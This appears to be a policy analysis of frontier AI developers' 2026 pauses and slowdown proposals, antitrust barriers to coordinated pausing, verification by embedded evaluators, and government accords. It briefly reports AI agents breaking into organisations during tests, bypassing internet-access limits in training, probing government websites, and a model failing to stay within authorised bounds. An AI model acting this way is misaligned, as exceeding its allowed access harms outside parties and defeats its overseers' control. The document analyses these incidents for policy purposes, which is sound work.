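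Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after that post, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later. A developer can pause risky training and still sell its finished models, so these pauses cost the companies less than halting all development would have.

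OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts describe the pause as a response to the behavior of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

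Three days after news of that pause, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do. This is the strongest case of restraint in the record because OpenAI gave up a planned product while competitors were about to launch theirs, but it was one company's response to a fault in one model.

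### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning about the danger of AI to humanity. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out his plan, which has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops.
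2. The companies coordinate, with help from the US and other democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

For the last step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves would be hardest. He compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI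 Research* notes that the plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own, a step that doesn't slow the company down. Amodei left limits on speed to an agreement. The evaluators could later check that companies were keeping to an agreed pace, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

His rivals replied the same weekend. Altman called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it. He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety. Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. These replies, along with the employees' statement in July, made it common knowledge that the heads of several leading companies supported a slower pace.

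Endorsing the idea did not show what those companies would do next, because a developer that intends to race has every reason to endorse it too, as with the promises Aumann discussed. The commitment to evaluators is more informative, because outsiders can see whether a company has let the evaluators in.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a collective slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused over the summer without any agreement, which partly supports his view. Pausing individually works when the danger lies in a company's own model, but it doesn't address a danger that remains because another developer carries on.

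### What went ahead anyway

Developers held back and pressed on in the same weeks, sometimes in the same company.

| Date in 2026 | Holding back | Going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pauses in some testing and training | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
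| 3 September | | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25 September | News of OpenAI's wider pause | |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| Mid-October | | Google releases Argon worldwide |
| Late October | | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon |

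Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Amodei, published an essay asking for a collective limit. He could say that Anthropic was not bound to slow down alone, but its release schedule gave rivals no evidence that it would stop first.

Google's behaviour is a more direct test of whether a visible pause spreads. OpenAI's September pause was highly visible, and Google announced a new frontier model five days later. It announced another, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after Argon's general release. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Kavukcuoglu said Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward". He added that Google's researchers and models were working together to advance capabilities faster while strengthening safeguards. Carbon too went first to selected cybersecurity experts. It topped an index of nine benchmarks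 with 59, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57.

Google's choice fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, but it has other explanations. OpenAI had said it would start again, so Google may have expected the pause to be short. Google may also have considered its own models safe enough. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind concluded that Argon was not significantly speeding up end-to-end AI research and that people were still involved in the parts it automated. That is an inability argument for the danger that most worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that can still make that argument has no reason of its own to stop when a rival loses confidence in its own safeguards.

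### Why the companies paused

The pauses followed incidents much more closely than thresholds. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lost the inability argument for biological weapons in 2025, they added safeguards and released their models. OpenAI did the same when it reached High for cyberattacks in February 2026. The exception was OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause some internal work on Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical. OpenAI paused alone, less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold or the break-in weighed more in the decision.

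Incidents may be more persuasive than test results. A threshold declaration concerns harm that might happen, and a company that has lost its inability argument can still believe in its safeguards. A break-in shows executives that their safeguards have failed. This would also explain why the pauses did not spread, because an incident at one company is weaker evidence about another company's controls. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same summer after separate failures, so the timing does not necessarily mean they paused jointly.

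The companies may have had other motives as well. According to Homeland Security Newswire, their planned share sales gave Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to hurry rather than pause, because each was trying to dominate the market first. The publication argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The 1975 Asilomar conference, for example, helped keep research on new DNA technologies from running ahead of the understanding of its risks. Homeland Security Newswire attributes Boeing's decision to hide the 737 Max's limitations to pressure to catch up with Airbus.

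Calling for everyone to slow down is different from slowing down alone. Such a call could help a company with a strong product protect its position, and it might reassure investors who are worried about accidents. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale while it worked on safety is some evidence of restraint, since it involved a real delay. But a company might also prefer not to sell shares in the months after an embarrassing security failure.

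Regulation is another reason, because a company that expects lawmakers to act may want to show that it can control its own systems and to help write the rules. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and Axios reported that week that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The White House was pushing in the opposite direction because President Trump did not want the United States to lose its edge over China, so government pressure to slow down was mixed at best.

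Computing power could also have been a factor. A company that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers, which makes a pause easier when chips are scarce. Anthropic was short of them. Amodei said in May that usage and revenue had grown at a rate of about 80 times a year in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten, the French site Clubic reported. But a shortage doesn't explain the timing of OpenAI's wider pause, which came within days of a particular failure, in a week when demand for its models did not suddenly rise.

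Some delays have nothing to do with restraint. The Decoder reported in July that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was still stuck in training while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta moved ahead with more capable models. Even OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have been partly commercial, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. Outsiders can't tell from the decision whether OpenAI made it for its customers' sake, the public's or both.

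## Whether a joint pause could be agreed and kept

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers would each pause if the rest did. They would still have to agree on the terms, and American law makes that risky for competitors.

### Why an agreed pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because the developers would promise each other not to build or release products for a time.

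Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) discusses the case in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and thinks courts might be more lenient towards a pause prompted by dangerous test results, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction. But a developer that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

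The risk depends on the form of the pause. Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described.

| Version | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each company decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | High | Companies promise each other to limit what they supply |
| Mutual auditor | In between | Each company contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops the others |
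| Legal requirement | Low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. For example, a contract that fined companies for racing could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a plaintiff could use that contract as evidence in court.

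Legal risk also makes a pause harder to reach. In the stag hunt between two developers, each gets 4 if both pause, and each must be two-thirds sure that the other will pause before doing so itself. If pausing together carried an expected legal cost of 0.5, each would have to be 80 percent sure. At a cost of 1, neither would have a reason to pause even if it were certain the other would.

Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) compares two rulings about casino hotels that suggest courts might disagree about whether a mutual auditor would break antitrust law. In both cases, customers accused hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in 2025. In July 2026 another appeals court revived the Atlantic City case, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that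 its rivals were also giving the software company private data. Developers that sent their test results to one auditor would also know that their rivals were sharing private data. But the facts of the two cases differed, and an auditor that announced only whether a model had passed would reveal much less than pricing software can.

### The first lawsuit

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed xAI) and Google on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies made this agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposals Amodei published that day. The plaintiffs cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, as an earlier step. They accept that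 a company may slow down on its own, but their complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

If the plaintiffs are right, developers create evidence against themselves whenever they publicly assure each other that they want to slow down. That would discourage the open statements that could give them common knowledge of each other's willingness to do so. The companies have a good defense against this complaint, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released or announced new frontier models within weeks of the supposed agreement, but they would lose that defense if they actually paused together.

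In mid-November, the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies had an agreement.

### Exemptions, guidance and laws

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but others wanted more. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver just to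 talk about safety.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

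The strength of this objection depends on the terms of the pause. If every company had to freeze at its current level, the leaders would keep their lead and Ferguson would have good reason to be suspicious. If only companies past a capability threshold had to stop, smaller ones could catch up. An exemption limited to the second kind of pause would be easier to defend, but the leaders would have less reason to want it.

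Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

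Companies have had no general guidance since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by July, according to aicentral's newsletter *The “Safety” Cartel*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats.

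Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover talks about the pace of development or release timing. A developer could probably tell its rivals how attackers got past its safeguards, but telling them when it planned to resume training would carry much greater legal risk. Guidance also limits only the agencies that issue it, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue, though courts might find the guidance persuasive.

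The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), it tells prosecutors how to assess a company's own compliance programme, so it doesn't address the question about rivals.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. Anthropic's draft bill would create a narrower power, CNA reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

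A developer that had only lost its inability argument would probably not meet that test, since being unable to rule out a danger falls well short of showing an imminent risk. The judge would also be ruling on a particular model, so a rival with an equally capable one could continue until evaluators reported on that model too. Neither this bill nor the other federal proposals for suspending dangerous systems had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

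A court could also stop several developers at once without any new law. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups used California's unfair competition law to ask a state court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Under such an order, none of the five would have to stop first, but the groups would have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry mainly because of what it might do. The same companies could therefore be sued by some plaintiffs for continuing and by others for slowing down together.

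### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Developers can make their own policies depend on their rivals' behaviour without signing an agreement. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 made some of its protections depend on whether other organisations "adopt similar protocols".

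OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may no longer apply.

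On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the third version of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Suppose three equally capable developers lose the inability argument at the same time, and none has released its new model. If they all have a clause like OpenAI's, which depends on a rival's release, their duties still stand because no rival has released anything dangerous. If they all have a clause like Anthropic's, which depends on having a lead, none has to pause because none is significantly ahead. Under that clause, each is free to continue even if the other two would have been willing to stop.

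A clause like OpenAI's can also lead every developer to lower its safeguards, but only after one developer releases a model with weaker ones. Suppose three developers each have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 4. Each of the three could then halve its own safeguards to 5 if it judged that this added little risk. None could go down to 4, because the clause requires them to stay more careful than the fourth.

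Anthropic's revision has a reasonable defence. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, argued in 2026 that one developer's pause would mostly "change who the front-runner is". Like other marginal-risk arguments, this one is stronger for misuse than for systems that might escape control.

The same institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, and a tie doesn't remove that condition. Fudenberg and Koh's tied firms sustain pacing in much the same way. A competitor clause could also work like this if the developer's duty lasts as long as its rivals hold back. The threat to resume would then give each rival a reason to stay paused.

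Anthropic stated an expectation, not a duty, and developers could easily end up waiting for each other to pause first. If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. If each instead promises to pause on 1 June provided the other has made the same promise by then, both must pause on 1 June. A plaintiff would probably call the second pair of promises an agreement, so clauses that match closely enough to coordinate a pause may carry nearly the same legal risk as a contract.

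### What an evaluator inside each company could confirm

Outsiders already test some models before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, PYMNTS reported. To verify a pause, evaluators would have to find out what a company is training, not just what a finished model can do.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September are better placed for this. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who work inside large financial institutions with broad access to data and staff. Each company can admit them without an agreement with its rivals.

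Amodei suggested that developers could limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably check the limit on computing power best. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and companies record which jobs their chips run. The evaluator could compare those records with the electricity and the number of chips in each data centre, and ask the company to explain anything missing. The records would also lead the evaluator to unannounced internal models.

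An evaluator would find it harder to check a limit on using AI to improve AI, because engineers use AI to write ordinary code all day, and the same assistant might fix a billing page and then speed up a training run.

Small experiments are the hardest to catch, and they could matter more than their size suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so using four times as many chips doubles the pace. A company that publicly stopped but secretly kept 4 percent of its research computing would then still advance at a fifth of its normal pace. Under any rule with diminishing returns, a company that cheats on a small scale would keep a larger share of its pace than of its computing power.

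Researchers can devise some better training methods during a pause with almost no computing power. Staff can also label capability research as safety research, sometimes honestly, because some work is both. A company could rent chips through a partner the evaluator doesn't know about. Even an evaluator who saw everything on the day of a visit couldn't confirm that the company meant to stay paused.

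Such leaks matter less if the evaluator notices them quickly. When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model must learn of cheating within a few months. An evaluator based permanently on site could probably detect a large training run that quickly, but perhaps not a series of small ones.

Evaluators need to tell a company's rivals only whether it is keeping to its limit. This would reduce the legal risk because it would reveal little about the company's prices or plans, although rivals that resumed together after a bad report would still be responding to one another.

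Developers could choose a limit loose enough to allow for some cheating. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 52 percent if all three labs cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 10, compared with 57 percent under near-total restraint by only one lab. An evaluator would also find it easier to tell 10 percent from 50 than to prove that a company was doing no capability research at all.

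A pause also needs rules for ending. Installed computing power doubles every six months in the model, so labs that stopped training for six months would restart with twice as many chips and advance about 1.4 times as fast as before. They would quickly recover some of the lost time, so developers would give up less by pausing, but the pause would also delay progress by less. Limiting the speed of development after the restart would prevent this, but evaluators would have to stay much longer.

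### What governments have offered

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a joint agreement so far. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
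- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish their audits. A developer could meet all the accord's terms while racing as fast as it can, which is why Gan's model predicts no slowdown from the accord. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but such a law would still let each company choose its own pace.

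The accord could help indirectly. Auditors already inside the companies could later check compliance with a limit on development speed, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Executives could discuss a pause at those meetings, but Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns even though the accord covers only safety controls.

This White House is unlikely to limit the speed of AI development. The Associated Press reported on the day of the signing that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CNA reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". If Congress passed a law requiring a pause, he could veto it.

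In June, though, his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. It might do the same to several developers after a serious accident, whatever the president thinks of slowing down in general.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI. The incident channel may still be useful, because developers in 2026 paused much more readily after accidents than after test results. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, American developers could learn of it sooner and check whether their own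 models had the same fault.

A treaty on the speed of AI development would be harder to verify than an agreement between American companies, since China and the United States would both have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which they quote, won't reassure Chinese leaders.

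### Developers outside the agreement

No foreign developer signed the White House Accord, including Cohere and the Chinese companies. If the leading American developers paused alone, foreign developers would have no duty to stop, and those that release open-weight models could put a dangerous capability beyond anyone's control once they reached it.

The leading American developers could still pause for a while and stay ahead. The Asia Society estimates that a two-month pause would erase most of their lead over Chinese companies, though the gap might close more slowly if those companies depend on copying American models.

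The Anthropic Institute says a credible pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and it warns that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. A pause among only American companies would not meet this requirement. It could still be worthwhile if they used the time to finish safeguards that were nearly ready, or to fix software flaws their models had found while attackers elsewhere still lacked models that could find them.
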